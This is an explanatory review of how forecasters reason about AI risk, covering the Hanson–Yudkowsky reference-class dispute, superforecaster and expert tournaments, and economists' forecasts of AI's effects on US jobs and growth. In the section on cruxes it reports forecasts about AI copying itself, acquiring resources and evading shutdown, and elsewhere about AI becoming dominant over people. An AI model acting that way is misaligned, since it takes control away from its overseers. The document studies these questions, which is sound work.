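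The growth class is much more reassuring about catastrophe. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, they disagreed most about the chance that one hand-written AI program would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Past speed-ups had involved many people and places, so Hanson expected the next one to involve a whole economy of machines. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he added that robots well integrated into that economy would be unlikely to exterminate people.

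### Does AI have an outside view?

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about method ten years earlier. Hanson asked what forecasts of superintelligence could be based on, if not analogy with other processes in which intelligence had grown. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He was taking a purely inside view of a system he had not yet built.

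By October 2005 Yudkowsky was arguing that nobody could forecast the date of AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he argued that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same source, and that AI has none. Hanson had suggested taking predictions by people who considered the coming event unlike anything before it, and working out what fraction came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess the result when he chose that class, and asked why he shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. The class of curriculum projects had worked for Kahneman's textbook because it was the obvious choice before anyone had an answer in mind.

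Yudkowsky declined to define "obvious" because he thought a list of criteria would only give people more ways to argue for the class they wanted. This makes his rule hard to apply, since two people can each find a different class obvious. But he was right to warn against choosing a class after forming an opinion, and that risk is the reason to write down classes and weights in advance.

Hanson replied the same day (2005, also in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*) that people could analyse any set of cases statistically, and that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. He cited evidence that simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition. That finding is real, but it comes mostly from repeated judgements, such as predicting students' grades, where researchers can check the formula against many outcomes. It doesn't show that a crude formula beats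 intuition when there are only three cases.

### Reference class tennis

*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a LessWrong post by a blogger called taw, used the outside view against Yudkowsky's side. Many LessWrong readers expected a "singularity", by which Yudkowsky usually means an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. Taw grouped this belief with other beliefs that a new world, good or evil, was coming, and said that such beliefs had a success rate of 0%. Taw invited readers to find a convincing reference class in which superhuman AI was likely, but doubted that they could.

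Yudkowsky replied that taw's scepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which had also never been right. He added "PONG" and told taw to make the next move in reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion. He proposed his class only to show that choosing one class from a hundred for a forecast decades ahead assumes the conclusion.

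In the same thread, a commenter called Roko gave a good explanation of why base rates can work, suggesting that cases that look alike usually also share the hidden features that determine what happens. Taw's class groups cases by a visible feature, belief in a new world. Religious prophecies and plans to build a machine share that feature but differ in what would have to happen for them to come true.

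In 1900 nobody had built a working flying machine or perpetual motion machine, so both had a base rate of zero. People could still have told them apart, because birds fly, while physics rules out perpetual motion. Taw answered that highly unusual events do occur but are extremely hard to predict reliably. Other commenters backed taw with cases where the outside view had done well, including against fears that coal or food would run out and claims during recessions that capitalism was ending. Yudkowsky accepted these as good examples but suspected they had been selected, since examples like nuclear weapons and the Internet would have made the outside view look worse.

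AI has now become superhuman at some tasks, including some in mathematics, which partly answers taw's challenge. But the new world has not arrived, so two beliefs that taw had put in the same class have had different outcomes so far.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects reference classes and analogies that people use for superhuman AI, such as human intelligence and corporations. Different ways of combining and interpreting them gave a chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and a chance of between 5% and 60% that AGI would control the resources humans now control. The paper concludes that reference classes give a non-speculative reason for concern, but that most of them do not support a chance of extinction above one-half.

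### Balls from the same barrel

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a reference class for self-improving AI, it would include the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative". But he preferred not to argue from reference classes, because any outcome would fit some class afterwards. People would compare a sudden takeover by one AI to the origin of life and a speed-up of the whole economy to the start of farming. If nothing happened, they would compare AI to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

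Yudkowsky then asked what the evidence for the outside view shows. Suppose a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments about ten days early, but finished each one only a day or two before the deadline. A forecaster can predict that the student will finish the next one a day or two before the deadline too, and ignore the student's reasons for expecting to do better. He compared this to drawing balls from one barrel, because the past cases resemble the new case as much as they resemble each other, similar forces produced them all, and there are plenty of them.

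Hanson warned in 2008 that people would make excuses for treating the next speed-up as an exception. Yudkowsky objected that the evidence for ignoring arguments for an exception came from experiments on homework and Christmas shopping, and had nothing to do with farming or industry. This is his best point, because the planning-fallacy experiments show that people are too optimistic about their own projects, and a theory of how AI might improve itself isn't a plan for a project.

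The barrel test is a weaker objection to Hanson's class than it first appears. Growing brains, spreading hunters and industrialising countries have so little in common that AI may be no further from them than they are from each other, so it could belong on resemblance alone. But the class fails Yudkowsky's other condition, that there should be plenty of cases, and the differences between its cases make each one less informative.

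### How well grounded are the abstractions?

Hanson replied in the comments that he had argued about AI at length and had never tried to end the conversation. He agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He thought the important questions were which abstractions (descriptions that keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest) a forecaster uses and how well grounded they are. Outside views tend to use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use features of a thing's internal workings and longer chains of inference.

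Hanson gave the example of a hammer in the 2008 debate. Its weight and volume matter for carrying it, and its colour and texture matter for hanging it on a wall, so a hammer and a mask can be alike for one purpose and unlike for the other. He classed humans, farming and industry together because each raised the growth rate, and economists have spent decades testing which features of an economy raise it.

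In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the one word "singularity" nearly settles the argument. He also distinguished two ways of predicting that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. One is to note that other people who drank it died. The other is to work out what the poison does to the nerves that control muscles, which a chemist can do without ever having seen a poisoning. The second way works for new events if their parts are familiar.

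Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* applied this to Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Human engineers produced that trend, so he expected progress to speed up if minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, but he would not say by how much. This kind of forecast uses causes to predict only the direction of change. It is persuasive as far as it goes, though Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments on people.

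Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* states his position most modestly. He called the past speed-ups a "useful if weak data-driven prior" and denied that any law forces the next one to resemble them. He thought they suggested that such events are very rare, that the gains have spread more equally each time, and that the main cause was always a better way of sharing innovations. New factors appear constantly in economic history, but very few have raised the growth rate, so he doubted that AI's ability to redesign itself would be enough on its own to do so. According to *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the EA Forum, he has since urged people who discuss AI risk to "vet your abstractions more".

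Hanson's demand is reasonable, but thousands of economists tested these abstractions on economies in which people did the thinking, so the abstractions are least secure when that changes. Yudkowsky's abstractions had no comparable testing. Events since 2008 have not clearly favoured either man. Hanson expected computer emulations of scanned human brains to arrive before hand-written AI, while Yudkowsky thought hand-written AI was likelier to come first. The AI that arrived learned from vast amounts of text instead. It has not leapt from powerless to overwhelming in days, and several companies have built comparable systems.

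### Kokotajlo's proposal and the objection to it

In 2021, Kokotajlo widened Yudkowsky's complaint in a proposal, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, to drop the terms "inside view" and "outside view". He had once urged people to use the outside view far more, but he came to object to the credit the term gave to untested methods. Someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset or may only feel that the idea is weird. Correcting for bias likewise gets credit from the experiments, in which people corrected their optimism by using records of past cases, but forecasters often just move their estimate by an amount that feels right and ignore any biases in the other direction.

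Kokotajlo also criticised the common practice of making some outside-view estimates, adding inside-view ones if the forecaster feels expert enough, and averaging them all with weights chosen by intuition. He denied that this was Tetlock's advice or the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when AGI will arrive appeared on both his list of things people call the outside view and his list of things they call the inside view. He did not object to the methods themselves, and thought each was appropriate in some situations.

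A later reviewer on LessWrong praised the essay's reasoning but rejected its main point as wrong and too absolute. The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views useful in practice and thought the slogan "taboo the outside view" had harmed conversations. People also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", the reviewer argued, and nobody concludes that we should drop those words. Avoiding a word briefly can help people find out what they mean by it, and they can then go back to using it. The reviewer would have preferred to ask people to pause and consider whether to name something more specific.

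Kokotajlo called this moderate version sensible but stood by the stronger one. He thought the disagreement was about what happens in real conversations, since some people had told him the slogan helped, and he suggested a poll. Another commenter proposed keeping the terms, with "outside" for reasoning that looks for patterns and "inside" for reasoning that looks for mechanisms, without implying that either is better supported. The same commenter thought that calling Hanson's growth modes "the outside view" had overstated their strength. The moderate version seems right, because the harm comes from the implied endorsement, which a forecaster can remove by naming the class and the number of cases in it.

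### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters still cite Kokotajlo's essay. The AI Futures Project linked to it in a December 2025 update to its forecasting model, and *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, also links to it. "P(doom)" means a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a post from August 2025, applies the argument to the reader's own career. It accepts that a typical person in a typical world should use typical base rates. But AI can now draft an academic paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon, so the post argues that historical base rates for what one person can achieve no longer apply. It borrows terms from both sides of the dispute, "unclassreferenceable" from taw and "pathetically overconservative" from Yudkowsky.

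A forecaster who claims that a case has left its reference class needs evidence that some cause has changed the outcome. That evidence varies by subject. Davidson's base rate for proving famous conjectures is already out of date, whereas Fairlie and Wu found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. A forecaster can therefore drop the old base rate for proofs and keep the one for graduates' unemployment in the same year, but should check the graduates' rate again each summer.

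## What surveys and structured debates found about the disagreement

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI for well over a decade without settling their differences. Since 2022, researchers have studied such disagreements by asking people on each side for probabilities and giving them time to change one another's minds. Three of these studies, two about catastrophe and one about the American economy, come from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock works with Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

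### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. They forecast alone at first, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's answers.

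Rosenberg and colleagues give the median forecasts for AI:

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, a much lower threshold than an existential catastrophe. Experts also gave extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats higher probabilities than superforecasters did, but the gap was much wider for AI. Some gap is unsurprising, since people who think a danger is negligible rarely spend their careers on it.

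The groups disagreed less about the near future. The experts' median forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

After four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when nobody will ever show them to be wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that these participants overestimated how worried other people were.

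The overestimate is good evidence of bias, but the extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence. An unbiased forecaster who thinks AI will be harmless until it is far more capable than people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

There is also a less psychological explanation for the disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same beliefs must agree once each is fully aware of the other's estimate. His proof does not cover people who start from different beliefs, and a choice of reference class is a starting belief. Two people can therefore reason perfectly and still disagree widely if one starts from the record of new technologies and the other from the record of dominant species.

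### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers' paper for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
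| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even so, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

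The climate questions suggest that one reason is the experts' greater optimism about technology, which helped their forecasts on AI but hurt them on climate. Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

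Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

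These results support the outside view over about three years, on questions where the past was a good guide. They are not much help in forecasting extinction, because the no-change rule predicts every year that humanity will survive, and it would be wrong only in the year of an extinction.

The organisers also found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. Short-range accuracy therefore doesn't help a reader choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

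Taken alone, the AI questions favour the experts. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters' (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). But all four resulted largely from the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are closer to a single observation that favours the experts by a factor of two to four.

That factor applies to forecasts of how fast AI improves. A forecast of extinction also requires a view of what very capable AI would do. Rosenberg and colleagues later asked a smaller group how likely AI was to outperform people at more than 95% of the economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants gave 88%. A sceptic who raised that 90% to 100% would have reason to increase an estimate of extinction by only about a ninth. Faster progress could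 matter more by leaving people less time to respond to problems, but the short-range questions did not test how well people respond.

More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers blamed the tournament for the stalemate. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who made robot arms. One participant admitted being unprepared to explain why AI was underrated, having forgotten that intelligent people thought it was mostly hype.

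Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023. They picked 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The team found them through recommendations from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

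The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century could be the most important in history. Over eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum. Every fortnight each also had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

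The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The researchers chose people who disagreed, so the initial gap means little, but it is informative that the gap persisted. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so a lack of time or understanding probably doesn't explain it, at least for these 22 people. The definition of an existential catastrophe doesn't explain it either. Besides extinction, the definition covered only a collapse lasting a million years, which a sceptic might think nearly impossible. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the two sides' median forecasts were still 1% and 32%.

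Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave a reason from outside the debate, which was that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one of the six cited a base rate, saying they better understood how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived.

### Which claim is extraordinary?

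Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that participants disagreed partly about matters beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. Worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, above all humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Participants also brought up the Industrial Revolution, the growth that followed earlier technologies, and past scares such as the year-2000 computer bug.

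Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried participants thought it was the claim that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

The maxim cannot settle this, because a claim is extraordinary only relative to a reference class. If a forecaster treats each of our species' roughly 300,000 years as a trial without extinction, Laplace's rule gives about a 0.026% chance of extinction in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 (77 / 300,078). The sceptics' final median was nearly five times that, so they had moved somewhat away from the record of human survival. A forecaster whose reference class is species that met a more capable one could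 get almost any figure.

Each side also needed equally strong evidence to persuade the other, so neither can win by pointing out that the burden of proof is heavy. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe is odds of 1 to 999, and a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. Moving a sceptic from 0.1% to 25% would therefore take evidence 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and moving a worried participant the other way would take equally strong evidence against a catastrophe.

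Sceptics and worried participants also differed about which methods to trust. Sceptics doubted that theories about the future hold up in a complicated world, and some disliked forecasts that rest on long chains of steps. One gave the example of old technologies that stay in use, despite predictions that they will disappear, because people are attached to them. Worried participants thought AI would change the world so much that base rates were a poor guide. One of them, whom the researchers call Wesley, argued more moderately that different reference classes give different starting points, which should at least cast doubt on very confident starting points. His point is hard to answer for the sceptic who gave a chance of 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, but has much less force against a sceptic at 1%.

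Participants' answers also depended on whom they trusted. The researchers asked them how their estimates would change if various events happened by 2030. Learning that several leading AI alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk would be among the most informative events for the worried side, but would not move the median sceptic at all. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried. Participants probably expected people whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, rather than planning to copy their peers.

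### Looking for a question both sides would accept

The main task of the debate was to find cruxes, events whose outcomes would bring the two sides closer together. Participants and researchers proposed about 250. The best crux was whether the testing organisation now called METR, or a similar one, would conclude by 2030 that the most advanced AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, who started 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap to about 21.5 points on average.

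Most of that small gain would come if the testers found nothing. The median worried participant's estimate would then fall from 25% to about 23%, since years would have passed without the abilities they feared. The median sceptic thought there was a 1% chance that the testers would find those abilities, and the median worried participant thought there was a 25% chance. If the testers did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which would still leave a wide gap between the two groups.

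These conditional forecasts are fragile. One question was whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When asked to spend ten minutes on it, worried participants treated this as one of the worst signs on the list. After about an hour's thought, the median worried participant would lower their estimate of existential catastrophe if it happened, perhaps because such events would provoke a strong response. One person's estimate would go to 90% and another's to 6%. Worried participants also mostly said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet several of them changed their minds during the project because of growing interest in policy.

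The two sides' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable in that time, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The median forecast for when AI would be as dominant over people as people now are over other species was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Many sceptics therefore accept that the comparison with species will fit AI one day, but expect this to happen centuries later than the worried participants do.

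### What economists expect for the United States

The third study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), is about the economy rather than extinction. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent about eight hours on average. They forecast the state of the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming that AI had reached a certain level by 2030.

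The researchers described three scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever a person can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

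The median economist expected the economy to stay near its past course, growing 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. The table compares that forecast with the one for rapid AI progress and shows the precedents that Karger and colleagues, or the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, give for the rapid-progress figures.

| Economists' median forecast | 2025 or latest | 2050 | 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Precedent for the rapid figure |
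|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1992–2001 |
| Labour force participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | before women joined the workforce in large numbers |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | lower than after the 2008 financial crisis |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 1939 |

Most of these economists thus expected, like Hurst, that displaced workers would leave the labour force rather than be counted as unemployed. They forecast that if AI progress is rapid, unemployment will rise by two points and participation will fall by more than seven. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation to AI by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, where participation is 59.2% in 2050. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. Compared with the Congressional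 Budget Office's projection of about 62% in 2050, the rapid scenario has some 19 million fewer people in the labour force, though part of the extra gap may come from the economists' greater pessimism about an ageing population.

The precedents are less reassuring than they look. American labour force participation has never been below 58% in the official monthly figures, which begin in 1948, so 55% would be a record low. When participation was last below 60%, about 80% of men and fewer than half of women were in the labour force. With today's gap of about ten points between men and women, a rate of 55% would mean that only about 60% of men were working or looking for work. The total would resemble that of the 1950s, but the causes and the people affected would be different. The growth figure has a similar problem. The American population grew faster after the war than it does now, so growth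 of 3.5% would raise output per person more today than it did then.

The medians also do not show how uncertain the economists were. For rapid progress, their median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1% and 7% for growth in 2050, and 45.5% and 61% for participation. When the researchers combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution, about a seventh of the probability was on a participation rate below 45%, which would be unprecedented in modern US statistics.

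### The reasons economists gave

Economists most often justified their modest growth forecasts by pointing to the delays that followed earlier technologies, especially electricity, cars and personal computers, in effect treating AI as another general-purpose technology. Others cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some noted that no rich country has sustained growth above 10%. On jobs, the usual themes were substitution by AI, retraining, demographic change and past participation rates. The fifth of respondents who expected the most growth by 2030 tended to argue from mechanisms, chiefly that AI would bring scientific breakthroughs.

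Assuming rapid AI progress, superforecasters and AI experts gave median forecasts of 54.6% and 54% for labour force participation in 2050, within a point of the economists' 55%. AI experts expected somewhat faster economic growth, at 5.3% a year. These differences are much smaller than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction risk.

The historical data shown with the questions and the narrow sample may both have pulled the forecasts towards the past. The survey displayed the data prominently next to each question, and Karger and colleagues suspect that some people stuck too closely to it. Kahneman advised starting from the base rate, but a chart gives everybody the same reference class to start from. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished, and only two of the 69 economists came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Reweighting the answers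 for experience and region changed little, but no weighting can correct for whatever kept the other 97% from finishing.

The forecasts of AI progress may already be out of date. Williams reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician and Anthropic's model Claude. This is far beyond a literature review, so in mathematics at least, the slow scenario was obsolete within a year of the survey. A similar panel questioned in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts.

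### AI or economics?

That last result bears on a dispute about why economists and AI optimists disagree. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of the July 2026 statement by economists, holds that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," a conclusion Karger and colleagues quote. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists more than a dozen published forecasts with their assumptions. Acemoglu's gain of 0.07 points a year assumes that AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI takes over every task within 20 years, and get growth of about 18% a year and a fall in wages of about 85%. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch, gives growth of 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings, although Erdil, its lead author, doesn't expect that.

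Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's view by splitting up the variance of economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. Some of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty, and some from disagreement between them. Both the uncertainty and the disagreement can be about the pace of AI or about its effects once the pace is known.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
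|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's effects is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI progress in forecasts of economic growth, and about 200 times as large in forecasts of labour force participation. Economists who agree on how capable AI will become still disagree about how fast firms will adopt it and whether new jobs will replace the old ones.

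Part of this result follows from the answers to the other questions. Suppose one economist gives rapid AI progress a 5% chance and another gives it 25%, and both expect growth of 3.3% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.18 percentage points (0.20 × 0.9), because neither expects rapid progress to raise growth much. If both expected it to bring Korinek and Suh's 18% growth, the same disagreement would put their forecasts more than three points apart. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress therefore has little effect on growth forecasts unless people expect rapid progress to raise growth substantially.

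Karger and colleagues also concede that two people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different AI capabilities. They expect this problem to be small, because respondents' written reasons suggested that most deviated from the scenarios in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics than the scenarios described. They also acknowledge that their most extreme scenario may be tamer than what some people in the industry expect.

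Some of the models Cunningham collected can be compared at the same level of AI. The GATE model gives growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Acemoglu's formula, with the same share of tasks and a cost saving of 14% on each, gives a total gain of 5.6% over a decade. Cunningham is right that the published forecasts assume very different technologies, but these two models would give very different results even if their builders agreed about the AI, because their economics also differs.

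Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement to one belief from economics, that production has weak links, so the steps AI can't speed up limit the whole process, as they do in research. Coey cites a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two leading growth economists, whose calculations suggest that output would be only 4% higher by 2040. Coey's explanation fits the survey evidence better than Cunningham's, and it gives the two sides specific things to examine, namely how many steps AI leaves to people and how much those steps slow the rest.

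### A dispute about history

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political theorists Mark Fisher and John Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who don't. They argue that the disagreement rests on different philosophies of how technology changes over the long run, not on technical or economic facts, and that technical expertise does little to resolve it. They leave aside whether the change would be good or bad.

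Fisher and Severini trace the transformationalist view to thinkers who inferred a law from past trends and projected it forward. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and inferred a general law of acceleration. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that a technological singularity was inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that each technology grows fast and then levels off, but held that its successor grows even faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini call claims of inevitability "strong" transformationalism. The "weak" version, which they associate with Bostrom, treats transformation as likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

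Fisher and Severini identify three questions that divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how far ahead a prediction should look, and what path technology follows. The 2023 debate allows a rough check. Its participants hardly disagreed on the first question, since both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of surpassing people at most kinds of thinking by 2100. They did disagree on the other two, with one side expecting AI to become the dominant power around 2045 and the other around 2450. Choosing a reference class often means answering the third question in advance. Grouping AI with electricity assumes that technologies spread gradually, while grouping it with the Industrial Revolution assumes that history contains sudden breaks.

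Their thesis explains why so few cruxes changed anyone's mind in 2023, but it makes the dispute sound more permanent than it is. Views of history imply predictions, and some of those can eventually be checked. In 1909, Adams calculated that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which no argument could have disproved at the time but anyone could check by 2025.

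## Jobs and extinction compared as forecasting problems

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to check it, whereas people could check Henry Adams's forecast. This limits what people can learn from the past as well as from the future. It also makes the debates about AI's effect on jobs and about extinction less alike than their shared comparisons to electricity and new species suggest.

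Job loss comes in degrees. Unemployment can end a decade at 4%, 6% or 15%, so a forecast can be partly right, and an economist can revise it when the next month's figures come out. Job loss has also happened many times. AT&T automated its telephone exchanges city by city, which gave economists many separate cases of who lost out and for how long. Economists can therefore learn from small losses even if lasting mass unemployment has never occurred. Extinction either happens or doesn't, and it can happen to humanity only once. It hasn't happened so far, but some researchers think this is very little evidence about the risk, because only survivors could observe it.

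### Why survivors always count zero

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 inhabited planets, half have a 1% chance of extinction per century and half have a 50% chance. After ten centuries, about 904 of the first thousand are still inhabited (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904), as is about one of the second thousand (0.5¹⁰ = 0.001). The roughly 1,095 extinct planets have no historians, so every historian lives on one of the 905 surviving planets and finds no extinction in its past.

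Suppose one of these historians doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on, and starts with even odds. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply those odds by how much likelier her evidence is on one kind of planet than on the other. She can describe the evidence in two ways:

- "Historians here find no past extinctions." This is certain on both kinds of planet, so the odds stay even.
- "This planet has lasted ten centuries." The chance of this is 90.4% on a low-risk planet and 0.1% on a high-risk one, so the odds become about 926 to 1 in favour of low risk.

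The second answer is right in this example because 904 of the 905 surviving planets are low-risk. People on Earth have only one planet to count, and they disagree about which description to use.

### The anthropic shadow

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that survivors will underestimate the risk of events that could have killed them. They called the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow". *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had made a similar argument about the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes could have allowed humans to evolve, so geologists were bound to find one of about that size in their past.

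Their main example concerns supervolcanoes. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 50%, and that one eruption in ten leaves survivors. Of 100 planets, 50 have no eruption in the first period, five have one and survive, and 45 die. Five of the 55 surviving planets have had an eruption, or about 9%, so the true chance is 5.5 times as high as their history suggests. If no eruption leaves survivors, the surviving planets will find no eruptions in their past, whatever the true chance. In that case, the three wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

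Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the problem by leaving Earth's survival out of the calculation. They considered events that would destroy every planet in a region of space. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late, so the events are probably rare. They calculated that the typical gap between them is at least 2.5 billion years, with 95% confidence.

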